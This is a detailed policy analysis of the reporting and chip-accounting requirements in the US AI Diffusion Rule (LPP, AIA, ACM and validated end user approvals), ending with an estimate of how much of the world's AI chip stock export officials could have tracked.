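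Three kinds of message went to BIS under LPP, all by email:

- Within 30 days of a shipment, the seller sent a copy of the owner's certificate.
- Before shipping 3,200,000 TPP or more, about 202 H100s, the seller sent a notice.
- When the owner had received its full 26,900,000 TPP for the year, the owner sent a notice itself.

BIS did not explain these amounts or the AIA threshold. They look like round numbers of H100s, at about 15,800 TPP each: 200 for the advance notice, 1,700 for the annual limit and 16,000 for AIA.

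### Adding up sales from several sellers

The LPP limit applied to a buyer's total purchases from all sellers, but each seller could see only its own sales. Outside the buyer's own company, only BIS could have added them up.

Suppose a Polish company buys 600 H100s from one server maker in March, 600 from a second in June and 600 from a third in October. Each order is about 9.5 million TPP, so each seller must notify BIS before shipping and send a certificate afterwards. By June, BIS can match the owner's name across the emails and see a total of about 19 million TPP. The October notice would bring the total to 28.5 million, over the limit, and BIS could call the third seller before the servers left.

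The notices can be used to count chips only if they state quantities. The regulation requires a notice of any large shipment but does not list what the notice must include. A seller would presumably give the number of chips, though it could argue that the notice only needed to identify the shipment.

The third seller can rely only on the buyer's certificate. Under the regulation, the buyer states that it has "not received" 26,900,000 TPP so far that year. In October the company has received 19 million, so the statement is true, even though the next shipment will break the limit. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security described a better certificate, in which the buyer would also confirm that the chips it was now requesting would not take it over the limit. The regulation's wording omits that confirmation.

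Smaller shipments would have been much harder to add up. A standard server with eight H100s has a TPP of 126,656, so 25 servers come to 3,166,400, just under the threshold for advance notice. If the Polish company had taken its 1,800 chips in nine shipments of 25 servers, BIS would have received nine certificates and no quantities. It would have known the owner and the sellers, and could have inferred from the lack of advance notices that each shipment contained fewer than about 202 H100s. For servers leaving the United States, officials could have found the quantity on a customs declaration under another new code, C75, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75* (2025) introduced. For servers from Taiwan, BIS would have depended on the buyer to report when it had reached its limit.

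A buyer of H100s might never have had to make that report. The duty arose when an owner had received the "maximum allowable" 26,900,000 TPP. At 15,832 TPP each, 1,699 H100s total 26,898,568 TPP, which is 1,432 short of the limit, and one more chip would exceed it. BIS would surely have expected a notice at 1,699 chips, but a buyer that read the text literally could have decided not to send one.

Another clause let an owner headquartered in Tier 1 count its chips toward the annual limit of a different company that would operate them. An American company could therefore own 1,500 H100s in Brazil and 1,500 in Kenya, with a local company running each group, and stay within the rules. If BIS added up chips by owner, it would see 3,000 chips and an apparent violation. To check whether the shipments were within the limits, it would need the operators' names, which the certificate did not require.

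### Where sellers could use LPP, and a proposal to shrink it

The rule also contradicted itself on which countries LPP covered. The text of the exception excluded only Tier 3. But a separate section on the limits of all license exceptions listed the ones sellers could use for advanced chips going to countries in groups D:1 and D:4, such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. That list included AIA (for model weights) and ACM but not LPP. On a strict reading, a Saudi hospital could not have bought even one H100 under LPP.

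This was probably an oversight, since BIS set up the C75 customs code to accept every country outside Tier 3, and CSIS expected buyers in the Middle East and Central Asia to benefit from the exception. But it mattered in the early months, because BIS let companies use the new exceptions as soon as it published the rule, four months before anyone had to comply with the rest. A seller to Poland had no reason to send in certificates then, since it usually needed no license anyway. Sellers to countries like Saudi Arabia had the most to gain, and for those countries the text was unclear.

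The Trump administration considered lowering the limit before it abandoned the rule. Fortune (2025) reported in February that some officials wanted a lower limit so that more sales would need a license, and in April the Taipei Times (2025) carried a report citing an unnamed source who put the figure at 500 H100s. BIS would have had much better records of purchases between 500 and 1,700 chips, because it would have received a purchase order and a stated use instead of a certificate without a number. It would also have counted those chips toward the country caps, which would have filled up sooner.

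### ACM: factories and warehouses

A chip may cross several borders before anyone uses it. It might be made in Taiwan, mounted on a board in Malaysia, built into a server in Mexico, and then stored in a warehouse until a customer takes delivery. Under a worldwide license requirement, each of those foreign moves could have needed its own application. The Bureau of Industry and Security created ACM to "minimize the impact of this rule on supply chains".

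A company could receive chips under ACM in any country outside Tier 3 to develop, produce or store controlled products. The company had to be private, which excluded manufacturers controlled by a foreign government, and it could not have its headquarters or ultimate parent in Tier 3. It could not use the chips to train an AI model, and the finished products had to be for customers outside Tier 3 unless BIS had authorized otherwise.

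The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM)* (2025) required exporters, reexporters and transferors to keep records accounting for the number of controlled items entering and later leaving each facility, and to update them at least every six months. It did not require a certificate or any routine report to the bureau.

For example, a factory might receive 10,000 H100s between January and June and ship 1,000 servers with eight chips each. Its records should show 2,000 chips still in the building. If a count finds 1,900, someone has to explain where the other 100 went. They may have failed in testing, or a worker may have stolen them. Neither AIA nor LPP required this comparison, because their paperwork covered only the chips that an owner received. But the regulation does not mention failed chips or require a physical count, and it requires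 numbers of items, not TPP. Eight chips received as eight items ship as one server, so the factory would also need to record how many chips each product contained.

It is not entirely clear who had to keep these records. The regulation places the duty on the companies that ship or transfer the goods, but Covington describes it as a duty of the private company that receives them. A factory that sends servers abroad is a reexporter, so it would need records on either reading. Whether a warehouse that stores someone else's goods would need them could depend on the reading. BIS could ask to see the records, but it would first have to know that the facility existed, and it would not have learned that from any notice under ACM.

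The lack of reports would have had a limited effect on a count of chips in use, because a chip in a factory is on its way to a customer, and that sale would need its own license or exception. If BIS had added factory stocks to sales, it would have counted many chips twice. Storage was a greater risk, because ACM set no time limit. A dealer could have held thousands of H100s in a warehouse for years without reporting them to BIS.

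The day after the rule appeared, BIS added a condition to both AIA and ACM. Loose chips now qualified only if they came from a designer that BIS had approved or authorized, Perkins Coie explain. BIS worried that a contract chipmaker might accept a customer's false account of how powerful a design was. The same companion rule required chipmakers to report every quarter on the advanced chips they made for authorized designers. Covington point out that chipmakers did not have to report on chips made for approved designers, mostly large Western companies. BIS would therefore have learned about newcomers to chip design from the reports, but little about the established firms.

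BIS also widened an older exception from country groups D:1 and D:4 to every country outside Tier 3. The exception covered chips above the 3A090.a threshold that were not designed or marketed for data centers. A seller of graphics cards such as the RTX 4090 could use it without notifying BIS.

### Three buyers in Germany and Poland

The table compares the same purchases in two countries to show the differences. It assumes that each buyer is a private company with no foreign parent, making its first purchase of the year in a single shipment from a server maker in Taiwan.

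| Purchase | Buyer in Germany (Tier 1) | Buyer in Poland (Tier 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 H100s (2.4 million TPP) | AIA. The seller keeps a certificate. BIS receives nothing. | LPP. BIS receives a certificate within 30 days, with the owner's name but no quantity. |
| 1,500 H100s (23.7 million TPP) | AIA. The seller keeps a certificate. BIS receives nothing. | LPP. BIS receives a notice before shipment and a certificate within 30 days. |
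| 20,000 H100s (317 million TPP) | AIA. BIS receives a certificate before the first shipment, with the owner's name but no quantity. | License. BIS receives the quantity, purchase order, end user and end use, and adds 317 million TPP to Poland's total. |

Officials could infer from the certificate that the largest German buyer was receiving at least about 16,000 H100s, but they could not tell whether it was receiving 16,000 or 160,000. The same order in Poland would have used 40 percent of the country's three-year allocation, and BIS would have known the exact number of chips before any left Taiwan.

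BIS would have had a record of a Polish laboratory's purchase of 150 H100s but not of a German company's purchase of 15,000, because 15,000 H100s come to about 237 million TPP, below the AIA threshold of 253 million. If the servers had shipped from the United States, BIS would have had the quantities for all six purchases from customs declarations.

### The case for asking partners for less

Reporting was thus deliberately lightest for the partner countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the rule made "minimal changes" for them, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* concludes that there were "effectively no export restrictions" on them.

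The main argument for the design is that these shipments posed less risk. BIS had chosen these countries because their governments had taken measures against diversion, and CSIS infers that it wanted partners whose reexport controls and enforcement resembled its own. Officials have limited time, and reviewing a German carmaker's order would leave them less of it to check an unknown company in a country with weaker controls.

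The AIA certificate also restricted shipments out of Tier 1. Owners could move chips freely from Germany to France, but they had promised not to send them to a company outside Tier 1 without authorization. A sale from Germany to Poland would have needed a license or an exception such as LPP, and either would have created a record at BIS. Monitoring shipments out of Tier 1 but not those within it makes sense for preventing diversion. Investigators can also use the signed promise against an owner that breaks it.

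Buyers probably cared more about speed than about paperwork. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that filing for a license exception took an average of an hour and a half, and a submission to its online licensing system about half an hour. But a licensing decision could take up to 90 days, and shipments that needed no license avoided that wait. A delay that long might have led a German or Japanese company to postpone a data center, and its government to complain to Washington.

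These are good reasons for not requiring licenses from partners, but they do not explain why BIS asked for so little information. BIS wrote that some risk of diversion remained even when the buyer was a validated company in an allied country with strong export controls. If a German owner below the threshold had broken its promise and sold its chips abroad, BIS would have had no certificate showing that the owner ever had them. BIS could have required the AIA certificate to state the quantity, which the seller already had on its invoice, and collected copies once a year without delaying any shipments.

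## Approved data-center companies and their twice-yearly chip reports

BIS asked much more of the companies that would own the largest data centers. A company that became a validated end user (VEU) could receive advanced AI chips without a license for each order, and its chips did not count against any country's allocation. In return, it had to report to BIS twice a year on how many chips it had and what had happened to them. Unlike the license applications and certificates described so far, which recorded sales, these reports would have recorded chips already in data centers.

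The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a single approval for data centers in the autumn of 2024. In *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), BIS promised "new reporting requirements specific to data center operations". The Diffusion Rule split that approval into two, universal and national, and added a longer list of duties.

### Who could get approval

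Universal approval was for companies that were headquartered in Tier 1 or whose ultimate parent was. Microsoft, for example, could have built data centers in any country outside Tier 3 with a single approval. National approval was open to companies from anywhere outside Tier 3, but it covered only one country. An Indian cloud company that wanted data centers in India and Indonesia would have needed two approvals.

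The owner of the chips had to apply for approval. In a large data center, one company may own the building, another may own the chips, and a third may run the machines, so BIS required a separate approval for the operator if it was not the owner. The owner had to name the other companies involved and get signed commitments from them. BIS would therefore have known who controlled the chips as well as who had paid for them, which the certificates under the license exceptions did not show.

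A committee of officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State decides on applications. Approval requires a unanimous vote, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*. For universal approval, the Bureau of Industry and Security aimed to decide within 30 days of receiving a complete application and promised not to add conditions beyond the published ones. It set no deadline for national approval and kept the right to add country-specific conditions.

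The regulation was inconsistent about the role of foreign governments in national approval. One clause allowed US officials to seek assurances from the government of the country where the data center would be. Another made approval depend on an arrangement with the company's own government. These are different governments when a company builds abroad, as when an Indian company builds a data center in Indonesia.

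BIS planned to name every approved company in the regulations so that sellers could check whether a buyer was approved. A company could list a corporate address instead of the data center's, so the public list might not have shown where the chips were, but BIS would have had the physical addresses. Approved companies also had to report loans from Tier 3 entities, including Chinese investors, and ownership stakes held by them, except for very small stakes in some listed companies.

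### Limits as shares of a company's chips

Universal approval limited where a company could put its computing power but set no fixed number of chips. A company could have no more than 25 percent of its computing power outside Tier 1, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside Tier 1. A US company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. The table applies these limits to a US company that owns one million H100-equivalents.

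| Location | Maximum share | Maximum number of H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the United States | 50% | 500,000 |
| Outside Tier 1 | 25% | 250,000 |
| Any one Tier 2 country | 7% | 70,000 |

The company could, for example, have kept 500,000 in the United States, a combined 250,000 in Germany and Japan, 70,000 each in India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, and 40,000 in Malaysia. It would have needed at least four Tier 2 countries to use its full 25 percent, because three countries at the 7 percent limit would hold only 21 percent. A German company of the same size could have kept 750,000 or more anywhere in Tier 1, with no requirement to keep any in Germany.

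Officials cannot tell from export records alone what share of a company's chips is in one country. A company with 70,000 H100-equivalents in India is within the limit if it owns 1,000,000 in all, but over it if it owns 900,000. At least half of the total is in the United States, where buying a chip produces no export record. BIS therefore needed the company to report its whole stock, which it defined as all the chips above the 3A090.a threshold "owned by the entity and all its subsidiary and parent entities". This includes chips that a company designs for its own use, such as Google's recent TPUs, which would be missing from Nvidia's sales figures.

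The limits would have given BIS a count of the chips that each company with universal approval had in the United States, although BIS did not list this among the rule's aims. The count would have included only companies that applied. A cloud company with data centers only in the United States and Germany had no reason to apply, since it needed no permission at home and could use the AIA exception in Germany. A US company that wanted to keep its domestic total private could also have kept applying for individual licenses in Tier 2 countries, where it would probably have had a presumption of approval, but this would have delayed each order.

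The limits also gave companies a reason to overstate how many chips they had in the United States. A company already at the 7 percent limit in India would have had to own 100,000 more H100-equivalents in total to add 7,000 there. It could have met this requirement by building in Texas, or appeared to meet it by reporting 100,000 chips in Texas that did not exist. BIS might have caught a false report by asking Nvidia what it had sold or by visiting the site. Companies would have had less reason to understate their US stock, so any errors would probably have made the domestic count too high.

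It is unclear how the limits would have applied if a company's total fell. Suppose the company with one million H100-equivalents retires 100,000 old ones in Virginia. Its 70,000 in India rise from 7 to 7.8 percent of the total, even though it has sent no more chips there. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that a company could not "transfer or install" more than its share, which suggests that it could keep the chips it had but not add to them. BIS specified measurement dates only for the 50 percent limit, which applied on the two reporting dates each year. Under a literal reading, a US company could have gone above 50 percent in March and come back below it before August.

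### The national allowance

For companies with national approval, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set an allowance for each country, measured in TPP. The allowance rose every quarter until 2027. Each figure is an exact multiple of 15,825 TPP, very close to the TPP of one H100, so BIS evidently started from round numbers of H100s.

| Period | Allowance per company in one country (TPP) | H100s | B200s |
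|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633,000,000 | 40,000 | 17,600 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949,500,000 | 60,000 | 26,400 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 | 35,200 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 | 44,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 | 52,800 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 | 74,700 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 | 96,700 |
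| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 | 118,700 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 | 140,700 |

These are totals, not additions. A company with 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025 could add 20,000 in the first quarter of 2026.

BIS based the figures on the size of the clusters needed to train the largest AI models and how fast it expected those clusters to grow. It aimed to keep each company about 12 months, "or one generation", behind the cluster needed for the most advanced model. BIS did not publish its forecast, but the lag implies one. If 120,000 H100s in early 2026 was a year behind, BIS must have thought the most advanced models needed about 120,000 in early 2025. By the same reasoning, it expected them to need about 320,000 in early 2026. The allowance then stayed level throughout 2027, so by the end of that year approved companies would have been nearly two years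 behind by BIS's own forecast.

Even the first allowance of 40,000 H100s was enough to train a model just above the level at which the rule restricted a closed model's weights. Running for 90 days at 40 percent of their peak speed, a reasonable rate for a large training run, the chips would perform about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Approved companies also had to agree not to train a model above that level outside Tier 1 without permission, or to rent out chips for a company from outside Tier 1 to train one without permission.

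The allowance applied to a company's total across all its data centers in a country. A company approved for both India and Indonesia could have had 320,000 H100-equivalents in each country in 2027.

National approval could have been the better choice for some Tier 1 companies. BIS's web page about the rule said that companies from any country outside Tier 3 could apply for it "with certain limitations", but did not list them. In early 2025, a US cloud company with 100,000 H100-equivalents could have put up to 7,000 of them in India under universal approval, or up to 40,000 under national approval. By 2027, 7 percent of a company's stock would have exceeded the national allowance only if the company had more than about 4.6 million H100-equivalents in total.

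BIS did not make clear whether chips that a company already had would count toward its allowance. It called the allowance an "installed base", which ought to include them. But it wrote in the preamble that exports would count against the VEU allocations from the day the rule took effect, which would leave them out. The regulation explicitly excludes shipments made before 2025 from the country allocation, but it has no such provision for the national allowance.

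### What each company had to report

Approved companies had duties under two separate parts of the regulation. The table lists the duties that would have helped to count or locate chips.

| When | Who reports | What BIS receives |
|---|---|---|
| January 15 and July 15 | Approved company | Current inventory of items received and the dates it received them; for national approval, a list of current customers |
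| January 15 and July 15 | Seller shipping from one foreign country to another | Each approved customer's name and address, the destination, and the quantity, value and export category of the items |
| February 1 and August 1 | Approved company | Chips bought, moved and installed; total computing power; chips lost, damaged, failed, relocated or resold |
| Within 30 days | Approved company | Any theft, loss or tampering during shipment |
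| 60 days in advance | Company with universal approval | Moves of chips between countries, and plans to build in a new country |
| 180 days in advance of the first chips | Company with universal approval | The address of each new data center |

The February and August report was the most ambitious. The Bureau of Industry and Security called it a "complete facility-specific chip accounting" for the company, its parents and its subsidiaries. It had to list types of chips as well as quantities, so officials could have calculated each site's computing power. It also had to include chips that had arrived in a country but had not yet been installed.

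The sellers' report would have given BIS an independent figure for each delivery between foreign countries, such as a shipment from a server maker in Taiwan to a data center in India. These shipments do not appear in US customs filings. For shipments from the United States, exporters received two new customs codes, C76 for universal approval and C77 for national approval, according to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025). Together, the sellers' reports and the customs declarations would have given BIS the supplier's stated quantity for nearly every international delivery to an approved company.

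### Half a year at an Indian company

Suppose an Indian company with national approval starts 2026 with 60,000 H100s. Between January and June, it receives 20,000 more from Taiwan and 10,000 from the United States, and 400 of its chips fail. At the end of June, 500 of the new chips are still in boxes.

On July 15, the company sends BIS its chip inventory, the chips' arrival dates, and a list of its customers. The Taiwanese server maker reports 20,000 chips shipped to the company, and US customs declarations under code C77 show the other 10,000. On August 1, the company reports in its full accounting that it started with 60,000 chips, received 30,000, and had 400 fail, which leaves 89,600. Of these, 89,100 are installed and 500 are waiting to be installed.

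If the company had secretly sent 1,000 of the new chips to China before they reached its data center, it could have reported receiving only 29,000, but the suppliers' figures would have shown 30,000. It could have reported the missing chips as stolen in transit, but only within 30 days, and doing so would have invited an investigation. Its best option would probably have been to report the chips as installed or as failed. BIS could have disproved the first claim by counting the chips in the data center. For failed chips, the rule required disposal procedures that officials could verify, but it did not require the company to keep the dead chips or send proof that it had destroyed them.

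The reports would not always have matched, even for an honest company. The July inventory covered the six months to June 30, but BIS did not set a cutoff date for the August accounting. A company that counted its chips on July 31 would have included July's deliveries. Sellers also reported "items", so one might have listed 2,500 servers and another 20,000 chips for the same order. If the owner and the operator of a data center each held an approval, both might have reported the same chips. BIS could have prevented these mismatches with a standard form, but the regulation did not include one.

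The allowance also changed every quarter, while companies reported only twice a year. Suppose the Indian company had instead reached 150,000 H100s in March 2026, when its allowance was 120,000. By August 1, its allowance would have been 220,000, so the accounting would have shown the company well within its limit. Officials could have found the violation by working backward from the receipt dates in the July inventory. This is a good reason to require both reports, although BIS did not give it.

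The customer list would have given BIS the names of companies that bought computing time from the Indian data center, which shipment records could not show. The list did not have to state how much time each customer bought or what for. Approved companies had to keep usage logs but did not have to submit them. Companies with universal approval did not have to report their customers routinely, so BIS would have known more about the customers of an Indian cloud company than about those of Amazon or Microsoft in the same city.

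### The missing countries in paragraph 10(a)

Paragraph 10(a) of the guidelines for approved companies, which required them to report installed chips, seems to contain a mistake. It covered chips in a company's data centers everywhere "except" Macau, the group D:5 countries "and countries not listed" in Tier 1. Macau and group D:5 are Tier 3, and the countries "not listed" in Tier 1 include all of Tier 2. As written, the paragraph therefore required companies to report only the chips installed in Tier 1 countries.

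On that reading, the Indian company above would have reported no installed chips, because India is in Tier 2. A US company would have given BIS a detailed breakdown of its data centers in Virginia and Germany but not of those in Brazil or the United Arab Emirates, where BIS was more worried about diversion. The sentence has at least two other possible readings.

| Reading | Countries where the company reports installed chips by data center |
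|---|---|
| As written | Tier 1 only |
| Without the word "not" | Tier 2 only |
| With "countries not listed" as an addition, not an exception | Tier 1 and Tier 2 |

BIS most likely meant Tier 2 only. Two paragraphs later, it describes Tier 2 in almost the same words but without the "not", as destinations except Macau, group D:5 "or those listed in" Tier 1. That reading also fits paragraph 10(b), which requires the company's total computing power everywhere outside Tier 3. Together, the two paragraphs would have required details where the risk was higher and a total for the rest. If "countries not listed" were an addition, the phrase would be redundant, since Tier 2 countries are already among the destinations outside Tier 3.

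BIS did not correct the sentence. It was still in the regulations, unchanged, in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's copy of *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*.

The mistake would have mattered less than it seems to. The paragraph begins by requiring a "complete" accounting that includes the items listed, so BIS could have insisted that it cover Tier 2 data centers anyway. The exception also appears to limit only the report of installed chips, not the reports of chips a company had bought or transferred. Even if a company had read the paragraph as narrowly as possible, BIS would still have had the company's total computing power under paragraph 10(b), its January and July inventories, and its suppliers' figures. National approval covers a single country, so the inventory for that approval would have served as a count for that country.

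Chips would have been harder to track when a company with universal approval had several data centers in one country. Suppose a US company had 30,000 H100s in Brazil, split between São Paulo and Fortaleza. BIS would have known both addresses from the notices of new sites, and it needed a figure for Brazil to check the 7 percent limit. But BIS might not have known how many chips were at each site, because suppliers could have reported a corporate address. To find out, it would have had to ask the company for its records.

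Which reading is correct matters more for the United States. If companies had to break down the chips installed in Tier 1 by data center, BIS would have learned how many chips each of their US data centers held. If the breakdown was for Tier 2 only, as seems likely, the companies' US chips would have appeared mainly as part of a total. BIS could have used that total to check the limits, but not to find where in the country the chips were.

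### New sites and moves between countries

The rule required a company with universal approval to notify BIS 180 days before it sent the first chips to a new data center, and to give the physical address. A company sending its first chips to a new data center in Chile on September 1, 2026, would have had to notify BIS by March 5. Data centers take longer than six months to build, so the notice would rarely have delayed one. The notices would have given BIS a list of large sites about to receive chips, which neither license records nor customs filings provide.

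The company also had to give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries where it used the approval. BIS could then require a license for the move or add conditions. Under the original 2024 program, an approved data center needed specific authorization to reexport chips. The Diffusion Rule let a company move chips among its own approved sites, so universal holders had to give notice instead of first getting permission. Selling the chips to someone else still required separate authorization.

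The notice requirement had no minimum quantity, so a company that wanted to send one spare server from Brazil to Chile would have had to wait 60 days, just as it would for 10,000. Large cloud companies move parts between sites to repair machines, so they would probably have asked BIS for an exemption. Moves within a country needed no advance notice and would have shown up later, if at all, in the accounting for each data center.

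National approval had no equivalent 180-day notice. BIS had to approve each new country separately and would have had the addresses in the company's authorization letter. The regulation does not specify how a company with national approval would add a second data center in the same country, though the company would presumably have had to ask BIS to amend the letter.

### Checking that the chips were there

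An approved company had to keep its records for five years, let BIS inspect them, allow on-site reviews, and cooperate with audits of its facilities. If the company did not comply, BIS could withdraw its approval. For a cloud company that had planned around quick deliveries, losing approval would have been far worse than having to report honestly. But BIS might have hesitated to withdraw approval from a company that supplied much of a country's computing power.

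The rule also required an accredited outside assessor to certify once a year that the company's data centers met US government security standards for sensitive cloud systems, but the assessor did not have to count chips. Companies had until January 15, 2026 to meet the standards, which include keeping an inventory of equipment. The assessor would probably have looked at that inventory. BIS did not ask the assessor to compare it with the chip accounting, though doing so would have added little cost.

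Applicants for national approval had to describe how they could verify that their chips had not left the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the example of "the ping times to nearby secure servers". A ping is a short message that a computer answers as soon as it arrives. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server within one millisecond can be at most 100 kilometers away. Someone who has moved the chip can delay its answer but cannot speed up the signal.

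The method works well over long distances. Suppose a company has approval for a data center in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and someone moves its chips to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away. A server in Johor would wait at least 26 milliseconds for an answer, and in practice longer, since cables do not run in straight lines. But moving the chips to Singapore, only about 20 kilometers from Johor, would add just 0.2 milliseconds, which ordinary network delays would hide. The test could show that the chips were not in China, but not that they were still in Malaysia, which the applicant had to be able to verify.

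The server also has to verify that the right chip is answering. A smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Johor to answer in place of the chips. To prevent this, each chip would need to sign its answers with a secret key that no one could copy to another machine. The rule did not require chips to have such a key.

The rule did not require companies to run the test either. An applicant had to give an "overview" of its ability to verify location, which BIS could consider when deciding whether to approve the application. The later reports did not have to include ping times. Applicants for universal approval did not have to describe a method, even though they could have moved chips among many more countries.

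### Whether anyone applied

No company seems to have announced applying for or receiving either approval before May 2025. Some may still have applied, since export applications are normally confidential. An approval would have been easier to notice because BIS planned to name approved companies in the regulations, although a company could have started receiving chips under its approval letter before the regulations listed its site.

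BIS had enough time to approve at least a few companies. It let companies use the new authorizations as soon as it published the rule, and it aimed to decide on universal applications within 30 days. But most companies had little to gain by applying early. Until May 15, a US company could still send chips to its own data centers in India or Brazil without a license. Approval would have been useful sooner in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, where chip shipments already needed licenses, but applicants had to commit to expensive security measures under a rule that the new administration might change.

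Events in the Gulf later in 2025 also suggest that the largest potential applicants did not have approval. Microsoft was an obvious candidate for universal approval, but Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* reports that the company obtained export licenses for the chips it sent to the United Arab Emirates. G42 and the Saudi company Humain would have been natural candidates for national approval. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) reports that the Commerce Department approved sales to them that November, with separate security and reporting conditions.

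BIS probably never received a chip accounting under the rule. The first inventory after the May 15 compliance date was due on July 15, 2025, and the first full chip accounting was due on August 1. By then, Commerce had been telling its officials for two months not to enforce the rule.

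## How much of the world's chip stock the records would have covered

BIS never had a full set of these records to add up, but their coverage can still be estimated by comparing what each kind of owner had to report with outside figures on who owns the world's AI chips.

The table assumes that companies followed the rule and that BIS enforced it from May 15, 2025. The paragraph on installed chips is faulty, so for approved companies the table uses the likelier reading, that they would have reported site by site only in Tier 2.

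| Holder | Owner | Country | Site | Quantity | Later moves | How often renewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large US cloud company with universal approval | Yes | Yes for the US and Tier 2 | Tier 2 only | Yes | Yes, between countries | Twice a year |
| German company using AIA | Only from about 16,000 H100s | Only from about 16,000 H100s | No | No | Only sales out of Tier 1 | Never |
| Small Polish buyer using LPP | Yes | Probably | No | Only for shipments of about 202 H100s or more | Only if a resale gets a license | With each shipment |
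| Polish buyer with a license | Yes | Yes | Delivery address | Amount licensed, not delivered | Only if a move gets a license | Once per license |
| Indian company with national approval | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Twice a year |
| Factory or warehouse using ACM | No | No | No | In its own files | In its own files | Nothing sent to BIS |
| US company with chips only at home | No | No | No | No | No | Never |
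| Chinese company | Only if a seller applies or gives notice | Same | Same | Same | No | Once per filing |

Only approved companies would have told BIS more than once how many chips they had.

The notices in the last row cover chips such as gaming cards, which a seller could ship to China after notifying the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS made those notices more detailed. If the buyer planned to link the cards into a cluster, the seller had to state the cluster's total computing power and whether outside customers would use it. BIS would therefore have asked for more information about a cluster of gaming cards in Shanghai than about a German cloud company's H100s.

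### Who owns the world's AI chips

The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends. It estimates the number of chips starting from chip makers' reported revenue, then divides them among owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centers. It counts data-center chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei, but leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which are fewer. Its unit, the H100-equivalent, is almost the same as the one used here.

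Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held more than 70 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, mostly in chips of its own design. Chinese companies had just over 5 percent.

Google's share implies a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives an earlier Epoch figure, published on January 8, of more than 15 million. The later figure probably includes more of the chips sold at the end of 2025. Both totals are closer to counts of chips delivered than of chips in use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that a chip maker books revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be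 a server assembler, and that the chips may not run in a data center until months later.

Epoch does not estimate which countries the chips are in. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, gives a split by country that it credits to Epoch and the Federal Reserve: 75 percent in the United States, 15 percent in China, less than 5 percent in the European Union and 5 percent elsewhere. China's share is three times the share Epoch attributes to Chinese owners. Smuggled chips, which Epoch leaves out of its figure, would add only about 3 percentage points. The rest of the gap probably comes from different data, so the split by country is much less certain than the split by owner.

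### An estimate of coverage

The estimate below is an original calculation, not a published figure. It asks how many of the chips that existed at the end of 2025 BIS could have placed after the reports due in early 2026. It rests on these assumptions:

- The world had 20 million H100-equivalents. The five large US companies owned 14 million and Chinese companies 1 million. Smugglers had moved another 0.7 million to China. The AI developer xAI owned 0.7 million, all in the United States, and everyone else owned 3.6 million.
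- The five companies kept 85 percent of their chips in the United States, 10 percent in the rest of Tier 1 and 5 percent in Tier 2.
- Of the 3.6 million, 1.8 million were in the United States, 1 million in the rest of Tier 1 and 0.8 million in Tier 2.
- Where the owner of chips in Tier 2 had no approval, half of the chips had arrived under a license since May 15, 2025, and BIS knew the country. It had no count of the other half.
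- A certificate that named an owner but gave no quantity does not count as coverage. Customs declarations do not count either.

The estimate is weakest on where the chips are. It puts 72 percent of the world's chips in the United States, close to MUFG's 75 percent, but no public source shows how chips are split between Tier 1 and Tier 2 countries.

The next table shows the results in millions of H100-equivalents, with shares of the world total. "Full take-up" means all five US companies obtained universal approval and companies with national approval owned half of the other chips in Tier 2. "Half take-up" halves both. Under the widest reading of the reporting paragraph, approved companies must report every data center outside Tier 3.

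| What BIS could have known | Full take-up, likelier reading | Full take-up, widest reading | Half take-up, likelier reading | No approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips at a site | 1.1 (6%) | 14.4 (72%) | 0.6 (3%) | 0 |
| Number in a country, but not the site | 12.1 (61%) | 0.2 (1%) | 6.4 (32%) | 0.8 (4%) |
| Company's number, but not the country | 1.4 (7%) | 0 | 0.7 (4%) | 0 |
| No count | 5.4 (27%) | 5.4 (27%) | 12.3 (62%) | 19.2 (96%) |

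(Percentages are rounded.)

If take-up had been at least half, BIS would have had no count for between 27 and 62 percent of the world's chips. It could have placed between 3 and 72 percent at a particular site. Most of that wider range comes from one badly drafted sentence, which leaves unclear whether US data centers had to be listed individually. If they did, BIS would have known where most of the world's AI computing power was. Otherwise, it would have had a few very large national totals and site-level detail for only the small remainder.

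Coverage also depended on a few companies' decisions. If Google alone had stayed out, the share without a count would have been about 51 percent, rather than the 27 percent under full take-up. Google rents out computing power around the world, so it had good reason to apply. Meta has no cloud business, and individual licenses might have been enough for the few data centers it wanted in Tier 2. The last column is closest to what happened, since no company is known to have obtained either approval. In that case, the worldwide license requirement would have produced counts for about 4 percent of the stock.

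Changing the assumed locations makes less difference. If the five companies had kept 10 percent of their chips in Tier 2 instead of 5 percent, then under the likelier reading, the share that BIS could have matched to a site would have risen from 6 to 9 percent.

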